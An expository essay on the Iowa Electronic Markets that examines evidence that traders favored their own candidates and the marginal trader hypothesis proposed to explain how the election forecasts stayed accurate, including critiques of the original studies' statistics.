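# Trader bias and the marginal trader hypothesis in the Iowa Electronic Markets

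## How the Iowa market works and how accurate its prices were

The Iowa Electronic Markets (IEM) are small futures markets in which people trade, for real money, contracts whose value depends on an election result. The University of Iowa's business school has run them since 1988 for research and teaching. Researchers can see who placed every order and match the orders to each person's survey answers about the candidates, which ordinary stock exchanges don't allow. Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues did this for the first of the markets in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (1992). They found that traders favored their preferred candidates when trading, and that prices on the eve of the election came within one percentage point of George H. W. Bush's winning margin.

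These two findings seem to conflict. Trades set the prices, so if the traders are biased, one would expect the prices to be biased too.

### The rules of the 1988 market

The 1988 Iowa market opened on June 1 and closed on the morning after the election. The university's lawyers worried about gambling and securities law, and the organizers had to rely on an Iowa provision for betting pools among employees, so only members of the university could join. The 192 people who enrolled put in $4,967, or roughly $25 each.

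A trader began by paying the exchange $2.50 for a unit portfolio, a bundle of four contracts: one on Bush, one on Michael Dukakis, one on Jesse Jackson and one on "Rest-of-Field", which covered everybody else. After the election, each contract paid $2.50 times that candidate's share of the popular vote. The four shares added up to 100 percent, so the bundle always paid exactly $2.50.

Traders could then break up the bundle and trade the contracts one by one. This is where the forecast comes from. If a contract pays $2.50 times the vote share, its price converts into an expected share by simple division:

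expected vote share = price / $2.50

A Bush contract at $1.33 therefore implies a vote share of 1.33 / 2.50 = 53.2 percent. A trader who expects Bush to get 56 percent values the contract at $1.40 and should buy, while one who expects 50 percent values it at $1.25 and should sell. The organizers also considered paying a fixed prize for contracts on the winner and nothing for the rest, but prices would then have shown only each candidate's chance of winning. In a lopsided race, they would also have settled near $2.50 and zero early on, and traders might have lost interest.

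The market was a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers post prices. The computer held bids (offers to buy) and asks (offers to sell) in two queues, sorted by best price and then by oldest offer. Traders saw the highest bid, the lowest ask and the last trade price, but not how many offers stood behind the best ones. If the highest bid for Bush is $1.31 and the lowest ask is $1.34, a buyer can name a new price by bidding $1.32 and waiting for a seller (a limit order), or accept the $1.34 ask and trade at once (a market order).

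The system blocked short sales, meaning sales of contracts the seller does not own, and buying on credit. A trader who thought the Bush contract was overpriced could instead buy a new unit portfolio for $2.50, sell the Bush contract for $1.33 and keep the other three at a net cost of $1.17. If Bush got 50 percent of the vote, those three would pay $1.25. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999) call this a synthetic short position in *Wishes, expectations and actions*, a survey of research on these markets. It has the same payoff as a short sale, but the trader can never owe the exchange money.

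The exchange charged no fees and paid out all the money it took in, so one trader's gain was another's loss and the average return was zero. The stakes were small. The largest profit was $13.54, on an investment of $250, and the largest loss was $22.48, on $95. Forsythe and colleagues suggest that some people traded for the novelty or because they liked risk, while others trusted their own knowledge of the race, their reading of the news or their skill as traders. A trader's support for a candidate could bias this kind of confidence.

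### What changed after 1988

Later markets work the same way, but a unit portfolio now costs $1, so a vote-share contract priced at 53 cents is a forecast of 53 percent of the vote. The Iowa Electronic Markets' *2024 U.S. Presidential Election Markets* page invited traders from anywhere in the world. The prospectus of the Iowa Electronic Markets' *2026 U.S. House Control Winner-Takes-All Market* sets a minimum investment of $5 and a maximum of $500. Since 1992 the exchange has also run winner-takes-all markets, where a contract pays $1 if the named outcome happens and nothing otherwise, so its price is a forecast of the outcome's probability rather than a vote share.

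The $500 investment limit stops wealthy partisans from overwhelming the market, but it also stops clear-headed traders from putting in large sums to correct prices.

### The 1988 forecast

On November 7, the day before the vote, prices implied 53.2 percent for Bush and 45.2 percent for Dukakis. The results were 53.2 and 45.4 percent.

Polls do not split undecided voters between the candidates, so a fair comparison needs a common measure. Forsythe and colleagues used Bush's lead divided by the two candidates' combined share, which amounts to assuming that undecided voters will stay home or split the same way as decided voters.

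| Source | Dates (November 1988) | Bush's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 2–5 | 4.17 |
| NBC/Wall Street Journal | 1–5 | 5.49 |
| CBS/New York Times | 2–4 | 9.09 |
| ABC/Washington Post | 2–5 | 10.20 |
| CNN/USA Today | 3–6 | 10.64 |
| Gallup | 3–6 | 11.58 |
| 1988 Iowa market | 7 | 8.13 |
| Election result | 8 | 7.87 |

The market price came closer to the election result than any single poll. The price had the advantage of being more recent, but the market's average lead during the days each poll was in the field, between 6.92 and 7.16 points, was also closer to the result than that poll's lead.

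The market compares less favorably with an average of the polls. A plain average of the six gives a lead of 8.53 points, which misses the result by about two thirds of a point, while the market's averages for the same days miss by between 0.7 and 0.95 points. So the market clearly did better than relying on one pollster and about as well as averaging all six, though this was only one election.

### Did the polls drive the prices?

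Perhaps the traders copied the polls. If so, their own judgment, biased or not, would have had little effect on prices, and the accuracy of a market with biased traders would need little explanation.

Forsythe and colleagues used a regression to predict each day's price from the prices of the two days before, then tested whether adding a new poll improved the prediction. Only the surprising part of a poll should affect the price, since traders already know the rest. They measured surprise as the difference between the new result and the result expected from the same organization's previous poll and price movements since then.

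The researchers found no detectable effect of polls on prices over the busy period from September 1 to November 7 (p = 0.57). They found a borderline effect over the whole period from June 4 (p = 0.052), but it depended on a single day, August 25. An NBC/Wall Street Journal poll that day showed Bush 8 points ahead, after he had trailed by 11.4 points in its August 12 poll. The fall semester also started that day. Traders returning to campus made the first trades in over a week and exchanged more contracts than in the previous 24 days of the month combined, so the price would probably have moved even without a poll. When the researchers dropped that day from the data, the effect was no longer detectable (p = 0.79).

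The test in the 1992 paper rules out a crude version of the idea that polls drove the market, in which the price jumps with every headline, but the paper's conclusion that the data reject the idea itself is too strong. For the CBS/New York Times poll, the estimated effect in the busy period was 0.23 with a standard error of 0.56, which is consistent both with no response and with a price that moves point for point with the poll. The paper also notes that the polls swung by 22 points in August while the price barely changed, but traders exchanged only 15 contracts in the first three weeks of that month, and with so little trading the price would look steady whether or not traders followed the polls.

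### The longer record

One good forecast could be luck, but a 1999 survey by Forsythe and colleagues compared final prices with results for 106 contracts in 20 markets. The average absolute error was 2.39 percentage points. It was 1.75 points in the four large North American markets (the American presidential elections of 1988, 1992 and 1996 and the Canadian federal election of 1993). The largest errors were in the 1992 Illinois and Michigan primaries, where prices were far too low for Paul Tsongas in both states and too high for Jerry Brown in Michigan.

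The survey also checked whether the market's rules might push the prices of cheap contracts above their worth. A trader with $10 can buy 100 contracts priced at ten cents but can sell only eleven, because each sale requires buying a $1 portfolio and brings back ten cents. Optimists about long shots therefore have more influence on the price than pessimists. The final prices showed no sign of this distortion.

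By 2003 the record had grown to 237 contracts in 49 markets in 13 countries. In *Results from a Dozen Years of Election Futures Markets Research*, Berg, Forsythe and colleagues (2003) compared election-eve prices with final polls for 15 national elections that had usable polls. The average error was 1.49 percentage points for prices and 1.91 for polls. Prices were closer in nine of the 15 elections, but that count is weak evidence that they were more accurate, since a fair coin tossed 15 times lands heads at least nine times about 30 percent of the time.

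The record also includes a clear failure in 1996. The vote-share market for Bill Clinton and Bob Dole had been close to the eventual result for months, but it moved away in the last days and ended 4.53 points off. Berg and colleagues attribute this to a rush of cash from new traders. If they are right, enough money from newcomers can make even a well-established price less accurate.

The Iowa researchers' main evidence for the market's accuracy comes from the months before an election. In *Accuracy and Forecast Standard Error of Prediction Markets*, Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2003) compared each poll from the four presidential campaigns between 1988 and 2000 with the market price on the last day of the poll's interviews. Prices were closer to the final result significantly more often than polls were, except in the last five days of each campaign and in one stretch of 1988. Prices were also steadier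 and didn't jump after party conventions as polls do. However, the test treats every poll as a separate trial, even though dozens of polls in one campaign are compared with the same outcome, so the four elections provide less evidence than the number of polls suggests.

Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien, two political scientists, object to comparing Iowa prices, which are forecasts of the election-day vote, with raw polls, which measure how people would vote now. Early leads tend to shrink, so a sensible forecaster would discount a ten-point summer lead before predicting the result. In *Markets vs. polls as election predictors* (2012), they report that when polls are converted into forecasts this way, using the past relation between polls and votes, they beat Iowa prices more often than not. A trader who bet on the discounted polls against the market would have made money.

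They also found that in the 14 presidential elections from 1880 to 1932, before scientific polling, the correlation between election-eve betting odds and the vote was 0.96. In the 16 elections they could study between 1936 and 2008, the correlation fell to 0.65, and prices added no information beyond the last week's polls. Iowa supplied the prices for only three of those 16 elections, and they were winner-takes-all prices, so this evidence is only loosely relevant to vote-share contracts.

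The objection seems right. Traders could beat raw polls by knowing to discount a summer lead, without necessarily knowing anything the polls missed. But the puzzle about bias remains even if the market beats no other forecast, because discounting a poll takes judgment, and hopeful supporters might be expected to do it badly. The early betting markets are also hard to explain on a purely skeptical reading, because those bettors had no polls and still did well.

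### The elections of 2024 and 2026

During the 2024 campaign The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reported a price of 55 cents for the Democratic vote-share contract, which implies a ten-point lead for Kamala Harris. Donald Trump won the popular vote (Split Ticket, 2024). An early estimate in the essay *Seven lessons I didn’t learn from election day* had him ahead by about 1.5 points, while a polling average had Harris ahead by 1. The 55-cent price dates from the campaign, not election eve, so the comparison is rough, but an error of more than eleven points in the margin is very large compared with the market's earlier errors. Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets on the Iowa exchange and three larger ones, and reported that identical contracts traded at different prices on different exchanges that year.

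For the 2026 midterms, the exchange ran winner-takes-all markets on control of Congress. Gruca and Rietz (2026) report in *Forecasting 2026 Congressional Control* that the favored outcome in the joint market on both chambers shifted from a Democratic House and Republican Senate to Democratic control of both. The separate House and Senate markets were less clear, because Iowa and Kalshi, a much larger exchange, agreed on the House but disagreed on the Senate.

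Some of these markets are very thin. On January 31, 2026, the Iowa Electronic Markets' *Market Information* page for the joint market listed a best bid of 51 cents and a best ask of 73.5 cents for the leading outcome. The last trade prices of the five contracts added up to about $1.40, although exactly one of them would pay $1. Researchers handle this by dividing each price by the total, which turns the favorite's 73.5 cents into a forecast of 52 percent. When the bid and ask are that far apart, traders can disagree considerably without finding a trade worth making, and the price is only a loose summary of their views.

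### The Hayek hypothesis

The standard economic reason to expect good forecasts from a market like this one is Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. The Hayek hypothesis, as Vernon Smith stated it in 1982, holds that markets can work correctly even when participants know very little about their surroundings or each other. In their 1999 survey, Forsythe and colleagues posed the demanding version as a question: if each trader has only a piece of imperfect information, can the price be the same as if everyone had all of it?

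Errors that come from ignorance alone tend to cancel, so they don't seriously threaten the accuracy of prices. If one trader guesses three points too high for Bush and another three points too low, their trades push the price in opposite directions. Bias is harder to deal with because each candidate's supporters all err toward the candidate they want to win. Bush's and Dukakis's supporters offset each other only if they bring similar amounts of money and are similarly eager to trade, and nothing in the rules ensures that. People decide for themselves whether to trade, and in 1988 more traders called themselves Republicans than Democrats.

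The price gives more weight to people who trade more, risk more or post the offers that others accept, so it is not a simple average of opinions. This weighting could make the price more biased if the keenest partisans are also the keenest traders. It could also keep the price accurate despite other traders' bias if the people who trade most near the going price are less biased, as Forsythe and colleagues proposed in 1992.

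## Evidence that traders favored their own candidates

The traders in the 1988 Iowa market were unrepresentative of American voters. Of the 192 people who joined, 71 percent were men and more than 90 percent were white. Students were the largest group, and their most common major was business. Individual investments ranged from $5 to $420.

In September, Forsythe and colleagues compared the traders who planned to vote with likely voters in a national CBS/New York Times poll from the same week.

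| | Iowa traders (%) | National poll (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer Bush | 50 | 46 |
| Prefer Dukakis | 41 | 40 |
| Undecided | 7 | 14 |
| Republican | 46 | 31 |
| Democrat | 32 | 36 |
| Independent | 22 | 33 |
| Registered to vote | 80 | 67 |

The traders' support for the two candidates was close to the national figures, but far more of them were Republicans. (A footnote in the same paper calls the traders "too liberal", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.) The traders don't need to be representative, since they make money by predicting how other people will vote. Later Iowa traders were also unrepresentative. Berg and colleagues describe them as overwhelmingly male, well educated and well paid, with an average age near 30.

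The researchers surveyed traders about which candidate they preferred and matched the answers to each person's trades. They mailed a questionnaire to existing traders in the third week of September, gave it to newcomers at enrollment, and telephoned traders after each of the three debates and on election night. Between 100 and 142 traders stated their preference in each round. Some changed their minds. Bush led 47 to 42 percent among the traders before the first debate, but Dukakis led 51 to 47 on election night.

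### Two ways a preference could affect trading

The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many other people share one's preference. In this market, it would lead Bush supporters to expect a larger vote share for Bush than Dukakis supporters would, and so to value the Bush contract more highly. Bush supporters would then want more Bush contracts at any given price, so the two camps should trade differently throughout the campaign.

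The assimilation-contrast effect is a bias in how people interpret news. For example, people who watch a debate tend to think their own side did better than it did. After the same debate, Bush supporters would then raise their forecast for Bush and Dukakis supporters would lower theirs, so the two groups would trade in opposite directions.

Political scientists had already found this kind of optimism among voters. In 1980, 87.0 percent of people who intended to vote for Jimmy Carter expected him to win, and 80.4 percent of those who intended to vote for Ronald Reagan expected Reagan to win, according to survey figures that Forsythe and colleagues reprint in a 1999 paper. But in 1984, when Reagan won by a landslide, only 28.8 percent of Walter Mondale's voters expected Mondale to win.

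People might come to like the candidate they expect to win, so these figures don't establish that hope causes optimism. *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* surveyed uncommitted young voters four times in the month before the vote. It found that preferences shaped later expectations, but not the reverse.

Someone who knows nothing else about the electorate can reasonably generalize from their own vote, treating it as a sample of one. But the Iowa traders could read national polls throughout the campaign, so their own votes should have had almost no effect on their forecasts.

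Economists also objected to the voter surveys because respondents lose nothing by giving a hopeful answer, whereas a hopeful trader in the Iowa market could lose money.

### What supporters bought and sold in 1988

To test for false consensus, Forsythe and colleagues calculated each camp's net purchases (contracts bought minus contracts sold) for each day its members traded. The figures below are daily averages for each camp as a whole, not per trader.

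| Net purchases per active day | Bush supporters | Dukakis supporters | t-statistic for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush contracts | +1.12 | −1.59 | 1.85 |
| Dukakis contracts | −2.26 | +2.01 | −3.43 |

Supporters of each candidate bought his contracts and sold his opponent's, as the false consensus effect predicts. A t-statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction rarely arises by chance. The t-statistic for Dukakis contracts is well beyond that threshold, while the one for Bush contracts falls just short. The researchers reached the same conclusion with all five measures of trading they tried.

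Bush supporters traded on 92 days, so over the whole market they made net purchases of about 100 Bush contracts and net sales of about 210 Dukakis contracts. Dukakis supporters traded on 80 days, with net sales of about 130 Bush contracts and net purchases of about 160 Dukakis contracts. These amounts were modest, equal to between 7 and 14 percent of the 1,462 contracts on each candidate. Traders exchanged 16,498 contracts in total, so most of the trading cannot have followed party lines.

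A few rich partisans could have produced these totals, so the researchers also counted the net buyers in each group. On an average day, 62 percent of the Bush supporters who traded Bush contracts were net buyers, compared with 31 percent of the Dukakis supporters who did. Among traders of Dukakis contracts, 68 percent of Dukakis supporters and 39 percent of Bush supporters were net buyers. The t-statistics for these differences are about 5.

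The evidence does not fully support the 1992 paper's conclusion that the bias was pervasive. On a typical day, only about two people from each camp traded a given candidate's contract, and the same people may have traded day after day. The tests treat each day as an independent observation, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Traders with a lot of money did not cause the result, but a fairly small group of frequent traders could have.

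Inexperience doesn't explain the pattern either. The researchers separated trades made in a person's first seven days on the market from later ones:

| Net purchases per active day | Bush supporters | Dukakis supporters | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush contracts, first seven days | +1.63 | −0.20 | 2.41 |
| Bush contracts, later | +0.24 | −1.79 | 1.22 |
| Dukakis contracts, first seven days | +0.49 | +2.09 | −2.21 |
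| Dukakis contracts, later | −2.84 | +1.01 | −2.71 |

The gap between the camps was at least as wide among established traders as among new ones, although the gap for Bush contracts was too noisy to be clear evidence. New traders showed their preference mainly by buying their own candidate's contracts, while established traders mainly sold the opponent's. However, a week is a short time to learn, so the comparison cannot rule out slower learning.

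One result seems to be evidence against this bias. Women in the market favored Dukakis about as much as women in national polls did, where he had an advantage of 8 to 11 points among them, but they traded just like the men. The researchers took this as a sign that traders were trying to make money, but it is a weak test. Women made up less than a third of the traders, and a modest difference in how many of them liked Dukakis would have had only a small effect on their trades, even if every supporter was biased.

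### The debates of 1988

In the telephone surveys, interviewers asked traders which candidate had won each debate. Forsythe and colleagues (1999) break down the answers by the candidate each trader had preferred beforehand.

| Debate | Supporters of | Own side won (%) | Other side won (%) | Same or no opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bush | 47.6 | 19.0 | 33.3 |
| First | Dukakis | 69.0 | 4.8 | 26.2 |
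| Second (vice-presidential) | Bush | 28.6 | 51.0 | 20.4 |
| Second (vice-presidential) | Dukakis | 94.1 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| Third | Bush | 78.2 | 3.6 | 18.2 |
| Third | Dukakis | 41.3 | 19.6 | 39.1 |

If the last column counts as a draw, 80.4 percent of Dukakis supporters thought he did at least as well as Bush in the third debate, and only 21.8 percent of Bush supporters agreed. (The 1992 paper gives the 80.4 percent as the share who thought Dukakis did "better", which is wrong by a wide margin.)

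Bush and Dukakis supporters clearly judged the debates differently, as the assimilation-contrast effect predicts. But the candidates' performances also influenced their judgments. About half of the Bush supporters thought that Lloyd Bentsen, Dukakis's running mate, had beaten Dan Quayle, and one in five Dukakis supporters thought Bush had won the third debate.

To see whether traders acted on these opinions, the researchers calculated what fraction of each trader's Bush and Dukakis contracts were Bush contracts. After the first debate, that share rose by 4.8 percentage points within two days among traders who thought Bush had won, and fell by 4.0 points among those who thought Dukakis had. The changes were +1.5 and −1.6 points after the second debate, and +2.2 and −0.9 after the third. Traders who saw no winner made no trades in those two days.

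The results are in the expected direction every time, but the strength of the evidence is doubtful. The 1999 survey reports t-statistics of 14.9, 12.2 and 4.2 for the three debates, but values that large result only from treating the listed standard errors as standard deviations. If they are standard errors, as both papers label them, the t-statistics are about 2.8, 1.8 and 0.9, and only the first debate gives clear evidence of bias.

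Even a solid result here would not by itself show bias, because a neutral viewer who thought Bush had won the debate might sensibly buy Bush contracts too. The trades do provide some evidence that people meant what they told the interviewers, since they risked money on it.

### The Canadian market of 1993

Five years later, researchers ran a similar but larger market from the University of British Columbia (UBC) on the Canadian federal election. Forsythe, Frank and colleagues (1995) report in *Using Market Prices to Predict Election Results* that more than 250 traders from Canada and the United States invested over $30,000. In the House of Commons market, a contract on a party paid $1 times that party's share of the seats.

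The researchers tested for false consensus using traders' holdings when the market closed. They first removed as many unit portfolios, or sets of one contract on every party, as they could from each trader's holdings, because a unit portfolio is equivalent to cash and is no evidence of its owner's opinions. For example, a trader with ten contracts on party A, seven on B and eight on C has seven complete sets, and removing them leaves an unbalanced portfolio of three contracts on A and one on C. The researchers valued this unbalanced portfolio at closing prices and calculated the percentage of its value in each party's contracts.

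| Party | Share of all traders' unbalanced holdings (%) | Share among the party's supporters (%) | Number of supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 50.2 | 62.5 | 33 |
| Reform | 16.7 | 35.8 | 25 |
| Progressive Conservative | 9.7 | 31.5 | 30 |
| New Democratic | 4.9 | 17.4 | 17 |
| Bloc Québécois | 18.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Other | 0.5 | 13.5 | 9 |

Traders who supported the New Democrats or the Progressive Conservatives held more than three times the market's average share in their own parties. Forsythe, Frank and colleagues (1998) ran regressions in *Markets as Predictors of Election Outcomes* and found that party preference had a statistically significant effect on holdings for the four parties with more than a handful of supporters in the market.

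This is probably the best evidence of favoritism in either market, because it counts each person once and appears across several parties. But the bias was limited. New Democrats kept more than 80 percent of their unbalanced holdings in other parties, so they evidently knew that their own party would do badly.

The debate evidence was less consistent. After the English-language leaders' debate, 83.3 percent of Reform supporters thought their own leader had won, compared with 50 percent of New Democrats, 50 percent of Progressive Conservatives and 44.4 percent of Liberals. Over the next two days, traders who thought the Reform, New Democratic or Bloc leader had won significantly increased their holdings of that leader's party relative to other traders. The researchers found no significant link for the Liberals or Progressive Conservatives, and the Bloc result rests on three people.

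The traders who thought the Reform leader had won the debate already held 80.1 percent of the Reform contracts in unbalanced portfolios before it began. So their opinion of the debate may have come from their bets as well as their politics.

### Other explanations for the trades

More generally, traders may have bought a candidate because the price looked good, then told the researchers that they liked the candidate. Forsythe and colleagues reply that the trades they studied came after the traders had stated their preferences. This is true of most of the 1988 trades, but about a quarter of the contracts were traded before the September questionnaire. Their reply doesn't apply to the Canadian holdings, because the researchers used each trader's latest answer, often from the last week of the campaign, when many of the positions must already have been in place.

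A referee suggested another explanation, cognitive dissonance, which is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's plans. Someone who intends to vote for Dukakis but expects him to lose can relieve the discomfort by becoming more hopeful about his chances. The authors acknowledge that this predicts the same trades as false consensus. The effect on the market is also the same, since supporters overvalue their own candidate in both cases.

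The surveys were voluntary, and many traders did not answer. If strong partisans were more likely to respond, the results overstate the average trader's bias. Missing answers are less likely to explain the whole pattern.

Hedging can't explain why traders favored their own candidates, because hedgers would buy contracts on the candidate they opposed. The 1992 paper gives the example of an arms manufacturer who buys contracts on a pacifist candidate, so that the winnings offset lost business if the pacifist is elected. Similarly, a Bush supporter could buy Dukakis contracts as consolation for a Dukakis victory. If some traders did this, the others must have favored their own candidates even more than the averages suggest.

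Loyalty is a more serious alternative explanation. Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2018), in *Betting your favorite to win*, found that people were very reluctant to bet against presidential candidates and sports teams they supported. Optimism did not explain this reluctance, which came from a desire to protect their identity as supporters. A loyal Bush supporter might therefore forecast the vote accurately and still refuse to own Dukakis contracts. At least one Iowa trader openly traded for reasons other than profit. He sold all his Bush and Dukakis contracts to buy Jesse Jackson's, which were worthless by then, to "send a message to Jesse."

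The trading records don't show whether traders favored their own candidates out of loyalty or wishful thinking, which limits what can be inferred about their beliefs. The distinction is less important to the puzzle about prices, because buying for either reason pushes up the price.

Gruca and Rietz (2023), in *Peering into the Black Box*, examined orders in the 2020 presidential market and found that traders were more likely to hold Donald Trump contracts to the end than Joe Biden contracts. They attributed this to reluctance to sell at a loss, since the Trump contracts had fallen in value on average. Loyal Trump supporters would also have held their contracts, but the researchers had no survey data to identify them, so they could not tell the two explanations apart.

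## Who set the prices: evidence from the order records

Forsythe and colleagues considered three explanations for how biased traders could have produced such an accurate price in 1988. The accuracy may have been luck, the biases of the two camps may have canceled out, or a minority of less biased traders may have set the price. They rejected the first two explanations and settled on the third, which they called the marginal trader hypothesis.

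They argued against luck by pointing to seven more markets they had run by 1992: two on Senate races in Iowa and Illinois, three on the German parliamentary election of 1990, and one each on elections in Denmark and Turkey. They report that all forecast well except the Illinois market, where few people traded. One of the German markets ran in Leipzig, in the former East Germany, where people had gone more than 45 years without free markets or democracy. The 49 markets on record by 2003 make luck an even less plausible explanation.

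### Could the biases have canceled out?

When traders enrolled, 48.1 percent supported Bush and 49.6 percent supported Dukakis. By election day, Bush's support among traders had fallen to 46.7 percent. His supporters held 55.2 percent of the market's value at enrollment and 49.7 percent by election day. Bush won 53.2 percent of the vote, so the researchers concluded that the traders did not lean toward him enough for opposing biases canceling out to explain the price.

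This argument rules out only a crude kind of cancellation, in which people buy their own candidate at any price and the market works like a poll weighted by traders' money. In that case, the election-eve price would have implied about 49.7 percent for Bush. But supporters might instead start from a reasonable forecast, perhaps based on the polls, and adjust it in their candidate's favor. The two camps' biases would then cancel out if the camps had about equal weight, and Bush's supporters had 49.7 percent of the money.

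A formula from a recent working paper helps to show how much imbalance a market can tolerate. In the model used by Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, traders buy more contracts the further their own estimate lies above the price, and sell more the further it lies below. The price settles where purchases equal sales, which makes it an average of everyone's estimate, weighted by the money each person commits. If preferences color the estimates, then approximately:

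price distortion = imbalance in the trader pool × dependence of beliefs on preference

If either factor is zero, the price is undistorted. The model describes contracts on who will win, but the same averaging applies to contracts on vote shares.

As an illustration, suppose that a neutral forecast gives Bush 53 percent and that each camp overrates its own candidate by 5 points. Bush supporters then expect 58 percent for Bush, and Dukakis supporters expect 48. If Bush supporters hold 55.2 percent of the money and Dukakis supporters hold the rest, the price implies:

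0.552 × 58 + 0.448 × 48 = 53.5 percent

Although every trader is wrong by 5 points, the error is only about half a point. With the election-day split of 49.7 percent, the error is almost zero. Even if each camp overrated its candidate by 10 points, the enrollment-day split would produce an error of about one point, smaller than the average error in the large North American markets.

The 5 points are an assumption, since the researchers reported what supporters bought but not what vote share they expected. Money is also only a rough measure of influence on the price. But the example shows that cancellation is consistent with the 1992 figures, and it fits the election-day figures rather well.

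Cancellation explains the longer record less convincingly, because it would require the camps to be about evenly matched in market after market, or the bias to be small.

### How a minority could set the price

Economists often say that prices depend on the marginal trader, the one who would stop buying or selling if the price moved slightly, rather than on the average trader. Forsythe and colleagues point out that this trader is rarely defined in a way that can be tested. In research on dangerous jobs, for example, economists assert that the market will work correctly as long as the marginal worker knows the risks. Researchers usually can't identify that worker, so no evidence could prove the claim wrong.

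Suppose the lowest posted ask for a Bush contract is $1.34 and an enthusiastic Bush supporter would pay up to $1.50. The supporter pays $1.34, and being willing to pay 16 cents more has no effect on the price. As long as somebody keeps posting new asks at $1.34, any number of such supporters can buy without raising the price.

A trader who expects Bush to get 53.2 percent values the contract at $1.33 and would gladly keep selling at $1.34. The same trader could bid $1.32 for contracts from Dukakis supporters who want to sell their Bush holdings, and make a small profit from both camps. This seems to require only a sound forecast of the vote and a willingness to trade on it, although Forsythe and colleagues worried that, in theory, a trader would need to know the size and bias of each camp.

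Money is a more serious constraint, because the unbiased trader eventually runs out of contracts or cash if one camp is much larger. In Crane and Strumpf's model, unbiased traders with a quarter of the total weight would reduce the half-point error in the example by only a quarter. To remove nearly all of it, they would have to trade far more heavily than everyone else whenever the price differed from their forecast.

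### Who counted as a marginal trader

The researchers used the exchange's order records to identify marginal traders in the 1988 market. A day counted toward the definition if at least one of these things happened:

- At the end of the day, the trader had a bid or ask waiting within two cents of the day's last trade price.
- At some point during the day, another trader accepted a bid or ask that the trader had posted.

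Anyone with at least three such days between October 18 and November 7 counted as a marginal trader. Two cents on a $2.50 scale is 0.8 percentage points of the vote, so these traders posted offers very close to the market's forecast.

Market orders did not count, because they reveal too little about what a trader thinks. Someone who accepts an ask of $1.00 might have been willing to pay only $1.01, or as much as $1.50.

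The definition does not depend on a trader's opinions or motives. The man who sold everything to buy worthless Jesse Jackson contracts met it, and the researchers had to remove him by hand. They report essentially the same results when they set the required number of days at two to five, or narrowed the two-cent range to one cent.

The choice of dates is harder to assess. The 1992 paper justifies it by saying that the largest price movements came after the second presidential debate, but the 1999 survey by Forsythe and colleagues describes prices in the same three weeks as very stable. At most 26 percent of the market's trading took place in those weeks, and the busiest week, October 10 to 16, came just before them.

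The definition picked out 22 people:

| | Marginal traders | Other traders |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 22 | 170 |
| Male (%) | 100 | 68 |
| Republican (%) | 38 | 39 |
| Favored Bush in the initial survey (%) | 50 | 43 |
| Favored Bush after the third debate (%) | 60 | 49 |
| Average investment | $56 | $21 |
| Median return, whole market (%) | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Median return, October 17 to November 8 (%) | 11.6 | 0.0 |

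The marginal traders were all men, and on average they invested more than twice as much as the others. Together they put in about $1,230, a quarter of all the money in the market. They also traded more contracts and were active on more days. The differences in party and candidate preference are too small to be reliable in a group of 22, and the researchers found no clear differences in education, income, age or religion.

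Forsythe and colleagues read the higher returns as a sign of clearer political judgment. But the return for the last three weeks is stated as an annual rate, so for someone with $56 in the market, 11.6 percent comes to about 40 cents. Also, people who buy a unit portfolio and never trade earn a return of zero, and the 170 others included inactive traders. The comparison may therefore reflect differences in activity more than differences in judgment.

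Active traders also did better in Iowa's 2020 presidential market. Gruca and Rietz found that positions people later sold made money on average, while positions held to the end lost money.

### Were the marginal traders less biased?

To find out, the researchers repeated their test of net purchases for the two groups separately.

| Net purchases per active day | Bush supporters | Dukakis supporters | Gap | t-statistic |
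|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal traders, Bush contracts | +0.10 | −0.49 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Marginal traders, Dukakis contracts | −2.21 | +0.26 | 2.47 | −1.07 |
| Other traders, Bush contracts | +1.18 | −1.49 | 2.67 | 3.18 |
| Other traders, Dukakis contracts | −0.84 | +2.11 | 2.95 | −3.55 |

Neither gap is statistically significant among the marginal traders, but both are among the other traders. The 1992 paper concludes that marginal traders show "no indication of judgment bias".

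This conclusion is too strong. For Bush contracts, the gap between the camps was much smaller among marginal traders, but for Dukakis contracts it was 2.47, close to the 2.95 among other traders. The 2.47 is not statistically significant largely because the estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 2.3 contracts, compared with 0.8 for the other traders.

Testing whether the groups differ requires comparing the gaps directly, because a result can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups don't differ. The published standard errors imply t-statistics of roughly 0.9 for the difference in Bush contracts and 0.2 for the difference in Dukakis contracts, both far below 2. The data are consistent with unbiased marginal traders, but also with marginal traders who were as biased as everyone else.

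Multiplying each daily average by the number of active days gives totals for the whole campaign, which are also revealing:

| Net purchases over the campaign | Marginal traders | Other traders |
|---|---|---|
| Bush contracts, by Bush supporters | +6 | +97 |
| Bush contracts, by Dukakis supporters | −21 | −106 |
| Dukakis contracts, by Bush supporters | −139 | −69 |
| Dukakis contracts, by Dukakis supporters | +11 | +150 |

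(The 1999 survey labels the daily averages as covering only October 18 to November 7. That can't be right, because the marginal traders who supported Bush were active on 63 days and the period has 21.)

In three of the four rows, almost all of the party-line trading came from people outside the marginal group, which fits the hypothesis well. But Bush supporters' sales of Dukakis contracts, the largest flow of the four, came mostly from marginal traders. These sales may have reflected good judgment, since anyone who thought the contracts were overpriced should have sold them, whatever their politics. Dukakis supporters in the marginal group did not sell on balance, although their average is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

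### Did they recognize news?

Forsythe and colleagues also asked how marginal traders made their gains, and suggested that these traders could tell real news from noise. A trader whose forecast has not changed should sell when the price rises and buy when it falls. After real news, the trader should buy as the price rises and sell as it falls.

The researchers examined the 68 days from September 1 to the election. They counted a day as a news day if the Bush price changed by more than two standard deviations, which happened four times. Marginal traders traded with the price movement on three of those four days and against it on 52 of the other 64.

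The researchers then tried a second definition based on events that reporters later called important, such as the Teamsters' endorsement of Bush on October 17. An event counted only if the price also moved unusually far that day. The results were the same.

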